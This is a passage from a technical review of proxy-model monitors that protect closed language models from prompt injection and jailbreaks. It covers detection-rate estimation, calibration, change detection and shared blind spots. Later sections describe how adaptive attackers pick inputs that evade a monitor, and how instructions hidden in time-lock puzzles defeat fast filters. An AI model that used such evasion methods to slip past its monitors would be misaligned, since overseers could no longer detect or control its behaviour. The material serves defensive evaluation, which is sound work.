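The low agreement on single words may matter for attacks that depend on exact wording, such as GCG's strings. If the proxy and the protected model respond differently to small changes in wording, an attacker's last few edits may take over one but not the other. However, Chlenski and colleagues removed words from harmless prompts, and adding an attacker's words may have a different effect.

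A proxy from the protected model's own family seems to help a little. On BoolQ, median attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them, while prediction fidelity was about the same. Attribution fidelity was also higher within families on the other tests, except WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

Prediction fidelity can be high simply because both models usually answer correctly. Suppose the answer is "true" for half the questions and "false" for the rest, and both models have average log-odds of 5 on the first group and −5 on the second. Within each group, the two models' log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. The squared correlation is then zero within each group but (25/29)², or 0.74, over all the questions.

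Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by grouping the questions by correct answer. They then restricted each group to questions that both models got right.

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

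The gap nearly disappears for "true" and reverses when both models are right, so the figures for all questions don't prove that models agree more on answers than on reasons. The last two rows are also not a perfectly fair comparison, because requiring both models to be right restricts the range of their log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation.

A test of refusals could mislead a defender in the same way. Almost any two models with safety training will give a cake recipe and refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so a test made up of such prompts would give a high prediction fidelity. Agreement within a set of jailbreaks would be more informative. Still, overall prediction fidelity can help a defender choose between candidate proxies. It ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order as attribution fidelity did, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

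### Similar attention, different effects

The open models attended to much the same parts of the prompt. When Chlenski and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and layers, the median squared correlation between two open models was 0.904. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

One reason is that attention is never negative, while a sentence can push an answer in either direction. Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention with the size of each attribution, ignoring its direction. Attention then explained 20% of the variation over all parts of the prompt, and 14% over passage sentences alone. The distance that the open model's final hidden state moved when a sentence was removed was a better predictor. On passage sentences, it explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. A proxy can thus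 partly indicate how much a sentence matters to another model, but much less whether it pushes that model towards "true" or "false".

The finding means that similar attention in two models is weak evidence that they will respond similarly to an injected instruction. It doesn't refute detectors such as Attention Tracker, which uses a few selected attention heads instead of the average.

### Finding the decisive sentence

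An application could use attributions to remove an attack without blocking the whole text. For the invoice with the hidden instruction, it could find the sentence that most influences the proxy, delete it, and send the rest to the closed model. This would work only if the same sentence also most influenced the closed model.

Chlenski and colleagues tested how often Qwen 2.5-14B could identify the sentence in a BoolQ passage that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence, which they could calculate without using GPT-4o. Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time in the top third, where one sentence clearly supported the answer, and 47% of the time in the rest. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have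 been right 63% of the time. Results for the other hosted models were similar, at 76% to 86% in the top third and 43% to 53% in the rest.

Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help for this purpose. A model can be very confident without relying on any one sentence. This is common when the answer is "false", because the passage often doesn't mention the thing in question, and removing a sentence can't reveal the effect of missing information. Even among clear-cut prompts, Qwen matched the hosted models only 53% to 68% of the time when it answered "false", compared with 80% to 90% when it answered "true". A jailbreak that builds up a role-play over many sentences might be similarly hard to locate, because it does not depend on any single sentence.

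The most worrying result for a defender is that Qwen and a hosted model often had different most influential sentences when only the hosted model was wrong. In those cases, the two had the same most influential sentence in 40% to 49% of the clear-cut prompts, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer. If attacks behave like ordinary mistakes, a proxy that resists an attack will often fail to identify the sentence that misled the protected model.

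Many recent closed models return only text, so a customer can't repeat this test exactly on them. The customer can instead estimate how often the model gives each answer by asking repeatedly. For an email of ten sentences, with 20 trials for the full text and 20 for each shortened version, that would take 220 calls.

### Changing the instructions

In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues changed the models' instructions instead of the evidence, which is somewhat closer to a prompt injection. They used 400 items from ANLI, in which a model decides whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each of the eleven models ten alternative system prompts for this same task and measured how each prompt changed the log-odds.

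The new prompts made the models' answers more alike, raising average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But they changed different models in almost unrelated ways, with an average squared correlation of 0.092 between the changes. The squared correlation was only 0.095 even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had a prediction fidelity of 0.840 under these prompts. Improvements did not carry over between models either, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points when Chlenski and colleagues gave one model the system prompt they had optimised for another.

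The experiment shows that two models from the same developer can give nearly the same answers while reacting differently to changes in their instructions. But small differences between legitimate instructions are much milder than an attack, so an instruction to send a contact list to a stranger may affect two models similarly even if they respond differently to a rephrased system prompt.

Monitors that use very small draft models, or probes that detect any injected instruction, don't need the proxy and the closed model to rely on the same parts of the text. This match matters more when the defender wants to predict whether an attack will succeed or to find the sentence responsible.

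### Evidence that models are becoming more alike

Other researchers find considerable similarity between models' internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a common way of representing the world, even when they differ in design and training data.

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by how many of an input's nearest neighbours two models shared, much as Angell and colleagues did. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues then compared language models reading captions with vision models looking at the matching images, and found that better language models were more similar to the vision models.

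Models may develop similar internal representations for three reasons. As a model learns more tasks, fewer representations can serve all of them, so capable models have fewer ways to differ. Larger models can represent a wider range of solutions, which makes them more likely to find the same good one. Neural networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. If this is right, open proxies might become more like closed models as both improve.

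Researchers dispute how far the convergence extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger models and combining scores over many layers inflate the measured similarity. After they corrected for this, several measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size, but agreement on nearest neighbours still rose. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the trend when applied to the highest score over all layers, and treats overall convergence as an open question.

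Two models can agree on nearest neighbours even when attribution fidelity is low. For example, both may place an invoice containing a planted instruction close to other invoices, yet only one may follow the instruction. Nearest neighbours show how a model arranges whole texts, whereas attributions show how its answer changes when part of a text changes.

### Carrying probes and interventions between models

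A stricter test is whether something that works inside one model also works inside another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used neutral sentences to fit a linear map between the hidden states of each pair of models, then used it to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. A direction can serve as a probe, or researchers can add it to the hidden state to steer the model's behaviour.

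For probes, Sadeghi and Becker measured the share of above-chance performance that survived the transfer:

share kept = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the model's own probe − 0.5)

If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the transferred one has 0.84, the share is 0.34/0.40, or 85%. The actual shares ranged from 81% to 91%. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

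If the difference is real, it would fit the results on prompt injection, where detecting an instruction was easier than predicting whether the model would obey it. It may be that recognising a concept depends on structure that many models share, while the concept's effect on the output depends more on the individual model. This is only a possible explanation, because truthfulness and sentiment are very different from an attack.

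Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found more similarity in how hidden states affect output. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to find a rotation that lined up one language model's directions with another's. On 300 other words, the rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. This figure doesn't show how close either map came to the effect of steering with the second model's own directions.

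In Gupta and colleagues' two simple models, such a rotation was enough to stop an attack on one model's representation from affecting the other. Murphy and Brostow show that researchers can often estimate such a rotation and correct for it. An attacker or defender who doesn't know the rotation can't use the similarity this way.

Interventions can also carry over between models of different sizes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes mapping steering directions from a smaller model into Gemma-9b. Even when two models share a concept, they may express it differently. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives an example in which an internal feature for layers of rock makes Gemma-3 more likely to produce words such as "sedimentary" and Qwen3 more likely to produce their Chinese equivalents. A monitor that looked only for particular words in a proxy's output could miss that the two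 models share the concept.

All these experiments used open models, because fitting a map between two models requires access to the hidden states of both, so a customer can't fit one to a closed model. The results make it more plausible that a closed model has internal signals like those of an open proxy, but they don't let the customer check whether it does.

### Shared blind spots

Similarity also has a drawback, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above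 the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the agreement also depended on which two models were compared.

On the second set, with other factors held constant, models from the same company agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their common errors, and models with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A defender can't avoid common errors just by choosing two strong models from different companies.

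Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.653. If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, but it also works with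 the chosen answers alone.

A customer could therefore use CAPA to look for a proxy even when the closed model returns only text. Comparing wrong answers might reveal a closely related model that the developer has never announced. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. The customer would still have to test whether models that make the same mistakes on exam questions are also vulnerable to the same attacks.

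Shared weaknesses can help or harm a monitor, depending on how it detects attacks. A monitor that inspects a draft reply or uses a decoy task works better when an attack that takes over the protected model also takes over the proxy. But if the monitor relies on the proxy to recognise a harmful request, as GradSafe does, a disguise that works on both models also hides the attack from the monitor.

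The same problem can affect the guard model that reads the proxy's drafts. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without giving them the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). A guard from the same model family as the proxy might likewise accept harmful drafts that a less closely related guard would flag, although the experiment tested factual answers and not safety.

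Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding a second check. Suppose a proxy monitor and a separate guard each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the guard instead misses 60% of the attacks that the monitor misses, 6% get past both.

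## Estimating the detection rate on the protected model

The relevant detection rate is the share of successful attacks on the protected model that the monitor flags. A defender can measure this rate even when the protected model returns only text. Similarity between two models is a reason to expect that attacks on one will affect the other, but it doesn't give the defender a detection rate.

### The detection rate as a weighted sum

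Consider only the attacks that succeed on the protected model. Let t be the share of them that also affect the proxy, for instance by making it write a harmful draft or fail a decoy task. The monitor flags a share d₁ of the attacks that affect the proxy and a share d₀ of those that don't. Its detection rate on the protected model is

D = t d₁ + (1 − t) d₀

Suppose half of the attacks affect the proxy, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The detection rate is then D = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. A test that used only attacks known to work on the proxy would have given 0.95.

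| Share of attacks that also affect the proxy | Detection rate on the protected model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

Reading the proxy more accurately hardly helps when t is low. If the monitor flagged every attack that affected the proxy, the detection rate in the example would rise only from 50% to 52.5%. Choosing a proxy with a higher t would help much more, since each extra ten points of t adds nine points to the detection rate.

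t can differ greatly between protected models. Cai and colleagues measured transfer rates for violent requests on their two most susceptible draft models. If those rates are shares of successful attacks, the same monitor would catch 68% to 86% of successful attacks making violent requests on Llama-3-70B, but often less than 23% of those on Qwen1.5-72B.

Perplexity filters and PIShield avoid this dependence because they detect the attack in the text itself, whether or not it would take over the proxy. For these methods, d₁ and d₀ are about equal, so t hardly affects the estimate. The defender still has to test them on successful attacks, which can be harder to recognise than failed ones.

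GradSafe can have the opposite problem, because a disguise that works on the proxy may also hide the attack. If GradSafe flagged 20% of the attacks that took over the proxy and 80% of the others, its detection rate would be 50% at t = 0.5 and 26% at t = 0.9.

### Sending the same attacks to both models

To measure D directly, the defender runs a paired test. The defender fixes the monitor's threshold and collects attacks that were not used to build the monitor. The defender sends each attack to the closed model, using the application's real system prompt and settings, simulated tools, and no blocking by the monitor. A judge records whether the attack succeeded. The defender also runs the same attack through the proxy and records whether the monitor flagged it. The table shows a possible result for 800 attacks.

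| Outcome | Attacks | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the protected model and affected the proxy | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Worked on the protected model only | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Failed on the protected model | 600 | 500 | 83% |
| All attacks | 800 | 600 | 75% |

The monitor flagged 75% of all the attacks but only 50% of those that succeeded (100 of 200). A defender can compute the 50% without knowing which attacks affected the proxy, but the first two rows show whether the misses come from a poor proxy or a poor detector.

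An estimate from a limited number of attacks needs an interval. If the monitor catches a share p of n successful attacks, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. For 90 of 100 attacks caught, the interval is about 83% to 94%. For 9 of 10 it is 60% to 98%, and for 900 of 1,000 it is 88% to 92%.

Here n is the number of successful attacks, which may be far smaller than the number sent. At the success rates that Dong and colleagues measured for injections, a defender would need to send about 415 attacks to get 100 successes on Qwen3-8B, and about 25,000 attacks to get as many on GLM-5.2.

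The interval also assumes that the attacks are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of each test question but treats the question as the unit when estimating error. A defender can do the same by resampling whole requests, each with all its variants. If 100 attacks consist of ten requests in ten wordings each, and the monitor treats every wording of a request alike, the 100 attacks provide little more information than ten would.

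Closed models also answer the same prompt differently from one time to the next. Suppose one attack works in 18 of 20 trials and the monitor misses it, while another works in 2 of 20 and the monitor always flags it. Counting each as one successful attack gives a detection rate of 50%. But if attackers send both equally often, the monitor stops only 2 of every 20 successes, or 10%. The defender can account for this by weighting each attack by its success rate:

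D = Σ rᵢfᵢ / Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is how often attack i succeeds on the protected model and fᵢ is how often the monitor flags it.

Errors in judging which attacks succeeded can invalidate the estimated detection rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. A detection rate computed from such labels would mostly measure how often failed attacks are detected. People should therefore check at least a sample of both the recorded successes and the recorded failures.

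The defender should test new families of attack separately, meaning methods the defender did not use to train the monitor, supply its reference examples or set its threshold. An average over familiar attacks can hide a family that the monitor misses completely. The average also depends on how many prompts of each kind the tester collected, and a defender rarely knows what mix real attackers will send.

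Borderline harmless prompts, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, also need their own false-positive rate, because the overall rate can be low even when the monitor flags many of them. If they make up 1% of traffic and the monitor flags 30% of them and 1% of everything else, the overall rate is only 1.3%.

### Thresholds and reference examples

A defender usually sets the threshold with a calibration set of harmless prompts. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, the defender chooses the score that 5% of those prompts exceed. With 200 prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, or only the two highest if the target is 1%.

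Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well such thresholds work on other prompts. They compared four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a windowed perplexity filter, on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They calibrated each detector on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then applied it to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a target of 5%. Detection is the average over twelve jailbreak families.

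| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 6.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% |

Across the four models, MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds produced false-positive rates above the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Setting new thresholds on real users' prompts brought false positives back near 5%. It also lowered detection, as the last column shows, because part of the high detection under the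 Dolly thresholds had come from flagging too many prompts of all kinds.

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model, although the average AUROC reached 0.962. Detection also varied widely between attack families. For SAA, a jailbreak that puts the request in a template and adds a string of characters, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of prompts at the 5% target. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so a slightly different calibration set could have raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%. The perplexity filter had a poor average but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at the 1% target, so it could cover a gap left by the other detectors.

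MTK's scores also depend on the 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, whose hidden states the detector compares with those of the prompt being tested. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection at 0.2%, so the kind of example caused the increase. On Mistral, adding the SAA-like examples lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

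The results also depended on random choices. SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% when only the reference prompts were redrawn. The random seeds supplied with MTK's code ranked first of 50 runs by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth, so another draw would probably do worse. A defender should try several reference sets and recalibrate the threshold after each change.

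The study used published attacks that had not been adapted to the detectors, and it counted attack prompts whether or not they succeeded. Each detector also took its input from the model it was protecting. A proxy monitor would have the same problems with calibration and reference data, and its detection rate would also depend on transfer between the proxy and the protected model.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

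Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks that would succeed on the protected model, and the other 99,900 are harmless. A monitor that detects 50% of the attacks and flags 2% of harmless requests produces 50 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

where π is the share of requests that are attacks and F is the false-positive rate. Here it is 50/2,048, or about 2.4%.

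Someone who watches only the number of alarms could easily overlook a fall in the detection rate. If the rate fell from 95% to 50%, the number of alarms would drop by only about 2%, from 2,093 to 2,048, but the number of missed attacks would rise from 5 to 50.

The false positive rate affects the workload far more. At 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in three would be correct. If a threshold meant to give a 2% false positive rate gave 10% on real traffic, there would be 9,990 false alarms.

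At these rates, an application that blocks every flagged request refuses about 40 harmless requests for each attack it stops. Sending flagged requests to a slower judge or a person would reduce the number of harmless requests refused, and this second check would handle only 2,048 out of 100,000 requests. It couldn't catch the 50 attacks that the proxy monitor let through.

### Moving a detector to another model

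A detector's results can change drastically when a different model runs it. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) developed an instruction that tells a language model to look for prompt injections in student essays. These injections are meant to make an automated grader award a high score. A language model repeatedly improved the attacks, then improved the detection instruction in response. The final test used 100 clean essays and 143 injected essays from a university course, all 143 of which had previously earned full marks undetected.

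Liu and colleagues tuned the instruction on GPT-4.1-mini and gave the same text to three other models. The results after the eighth and last round were as follows.

| Model running the detector | Injected essays caught | Clean essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0% |

With 143 attacks, the margin of error is at most about eight points, so chance doesn't explain the gaps. The 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain, because the paper's table of clean-essay results labels that column Gemini 2.0 Flash. In that column, the share of clean essays flagged had been as high as 49% after the second round.

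The two weak results have partly different causes. After four rounds, Flash-Lite caught 21% of attacks with the instruction tuned on GPT-4.1-mini and 89% with one tuned on Flash-Lite, though the latter also flagged 19% of clean essays. Flash-Lite could do the task but needed different wording. GPT-4.1-nano caught 7% with the GPT-4.1-mini instruction and 34% with its own, so it was a poor detector either way, even though it belongs to the same family as GPT-4.1-mini.

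AEGIS is a judge that reads the text and gives a verdict, so these figures don't measure how attacks transfer from a protected model to a proxy. They do show that the detection rate depends on both the detector and the model that runs it, so a defender who replaces a proxy with a cheaper one from the same company needs to measure the rate again.

### Changes in the closed model

A paired test describes the closed model as it was on the day of the test. A later update to that model can change which attacks succeed, and therefore change t, while the proxy still gives every prompt the same score. The monitor's output would then not reveal the change.

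Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) give an early example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They applied one widely shared jailbreak to 100 sensitive questions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78 of them directly, and the June version answered 31. The number for GPT-3.5 fell only from 100 to 96. The versions had separate dates, so customers could have known that the model had changed.

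Even an update that makes a model safer can lower the monitor's detection rate. Suppose the monitor flagged 70 of the 78 prompts that worked in March, or 90%. If the 31 that still worked in June included all eight that the monitor missed, its detection rate would fall to 23 of 31, or 74%.

A model may change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's interface in August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October the balance had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but a difference in procedure is a less likely explanation because GPT-4o gave similar results both times. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) claims that even a dated version of GPT-4o changed between May and June 2026, because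 a strong effect fell to exactly zero in all eight repeated runs. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and a fault in the test could also produce exactly zero every time.

The model can also behave differently without any change to its weights, because providers may add a system prompt that customers can't see. The proxy runs without that prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Two involved employees acting without permission, according to the company, and one involved a faulty update. Because a chat product and a programming interface may use different hidden prompts, the defender should test through the same route the application uses.

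A provider's own filter can lower the monitor's detection rate among the attacks that succeed. Suppose 100 attacks would take over a closed model without the filter, and the proxy monitor flags 80 of them. The filter blocks 60, including 58 that the monitor also flags. Of the 40 that still succeed, the monitor catches 22, or 55%. Both systems catch the obvious attacks, so the remaining ones are harder to detect. If the provider later loosens the filter, more attacks will succeed and the monitor's detection rate among them will rise.

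### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can check for changes more cheaply than by repeating the whole paired test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts at two dates and measure how similar they are, counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. They then compute

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

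If two 50-token replies match at 20 positions on average when they come from the same set and at 12 when they come from different sets, the result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 12) = 16. To judge whether that could be chance, the customer shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recomputes the result each time. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as storing the weights less precisely, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the test detected differences between the replies of Meta's published Llama weights and those of 11 out of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

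*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's detection rate for less precise weights in smaller models was below 20%. The test could also report a difference when only the software running the model has changed.

Log-probabilities, where available, allow a more sensitive check for model changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and compared the average log-probabilities of the reply's first token. Of the 37 suspected changes they found, 34 affected models with public weights, and none were among OpenAI's 19 services. A defender who rents a proxy from a hosting company should therefore monitor the proxy for changes too, or run a fixed copy of its weights.

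Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in models that return only text by using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. To find these prompts, they send very short ones three times each at temperature 0, where the model should always return the most probable token, and keep those that produce more than one answer. A tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, and one answer then dominates. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A hosting company's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which a different model had replaced the one customers requested. The services were mostly inexpensive, and the method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too. It may therefore be hard to use on the most capable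 closed models.

A defender cannot tell from these checks whether more attacks now succeed. A hardware change can trigger them, and an update that affects only jailbreaks may not change the first token of an unrelated reply. A defender can supplement the checks with a small fixed set of attacks.

Before comparing results from two dates, the defender needs to know how much they vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan measures this by testing an unchanged model against itself. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other, compared with 27% between versions. If two runs of an attack set on the same day disagree on 5% of prompts, a disagreement of 6% a month later is little evidence that the model changed.

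A test that finds no change may still have missed a small one. If 60 independent attacks that failed before all fail again, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such attacks that now work is about 5% (1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049).

The reasoning setting can completely hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers matched those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment deliberately damaged a small open model, but a defender whose application sometimes shortens or disables reasoning should run the paired test at each setting.

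### When to repeat the test

The full paired test is due again when the provider announces a new version, or when a quick check finds a change that lasts longer than a few days. It is also due after any change to the application, such as a new system prompt, tool or reasoning setting, and after any change to the proxy, its reference examples or its threshold. If a new attack method appears, the defender can test that family alone and add it to the fixed set.

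When an application opens to users in another country or profession, the harmless traffic changes but the attacks may not, so the defender needs to measure false positives again and may need to move the threshold. Moving the threshold changes the detection rate, which the defender can recompute from the saved proxy scores and success labels without querying the closed model.

Because providers don't announce every change, the defender also needs to retest on a schedule. Eight changes among 53 services in 23 days suggest that a detection rate for a cheap hosted model can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI's services looked steadier in the 2025 data, so a full test every few months may be enough for them if the defender runs the small attack set every day.

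## Attackers who adapt, and inputs the proxy cannot understand

A paired test measures how well a monitor detects attacks that people wrote without trying to avoid it. The detection rate can be much lower in use, because an attacker who knows about the monitor can look for inputs that affect only the protected model, and because some inputs require abilities that the proxy lacks.

### Attacks selected to avoid the monitor

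In the earlier example, 80% of successful attacks also affect the proxy, and the monitor detects 77% of all successful attacks. An attacker who can tell which attacks don't affect the proxy will send only those, and the detection rate will fall to 5% even though neither model has changed.

Anyone can download an open proxy and test attacks on it in private, so the defender never sees the failed attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four stand-alone detectors against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four. These detectors classified text directly, but the team also defeated DataSentinel, which relies on a proxy with a decoy task.

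In the detector tests, the automated attack received the detector's score after every attempt. A commercial service would rarely reveal this score, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can compute it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. If nine attacks in ten are ordinary and the tenth is adaptive, the monitor in the example catches about 70% overall. That average could be misleading if the attackers who adapt are also the most dangerous.

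### Inputs beyond the proxy's ability

A proxy can also fail when no attacker is trying to evade it. A small model may lose track of a long document, read some languages poorly or be unable to follow complicated instructions. Its draft reply to an attack may then be harmless nonsense, and it may fail a decoy task on harmless text.

The size of the problem depends on which open model serves as the proxy. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rose to six months when the open model had to score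 strictly higher than the earlier leading model. The average difference in score was 8 points.

The gap to a cheap proxy is much larger.

| Model | Released | Index score | Points below GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 158.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (open) | July 2024 | 129.1 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4, first version (closed) | March 2023 | 126.0 | 32.3 |
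| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | July 2024 | 115.5 | 42.7 |

PIShield and Zenity's probe both use Llama-3.1-8B as their proxy. It trails GPT-5.5 by more than five times the average gap between the best open and best closed models. It also scores below the first GPT-4, which came out three years before GPT-5.5. Many of the draft models that Cai and colleagues tested are even smaller.

Epoch AI warns that four months may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. Its research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors match the best models within a year. A defender can therefore narrow the gap considerably by choosing a recent small model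 instead of one from 2024.

A more capable model isn't always a better proxy. GPT-4 copied attacks too faithfully to work as a repeater, and the index doesn't measure how easily an attack can take over a model. A defender can test for missing abilities by giving the proxy harmless tasks that match the application's real traffic in language, length and difficulty. The application can then send the kinds of input that the proxy handles badly to a different check.

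### A theoretical limit on prompt filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some models no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can catch every harmful input. Most small proxies would be that much faster than the model they protect.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to open it, and using many computers at once doesn't speed it up. Ball and colleagues construct a model that can open puzzles concealed in ordinary-looking prompts and follow the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

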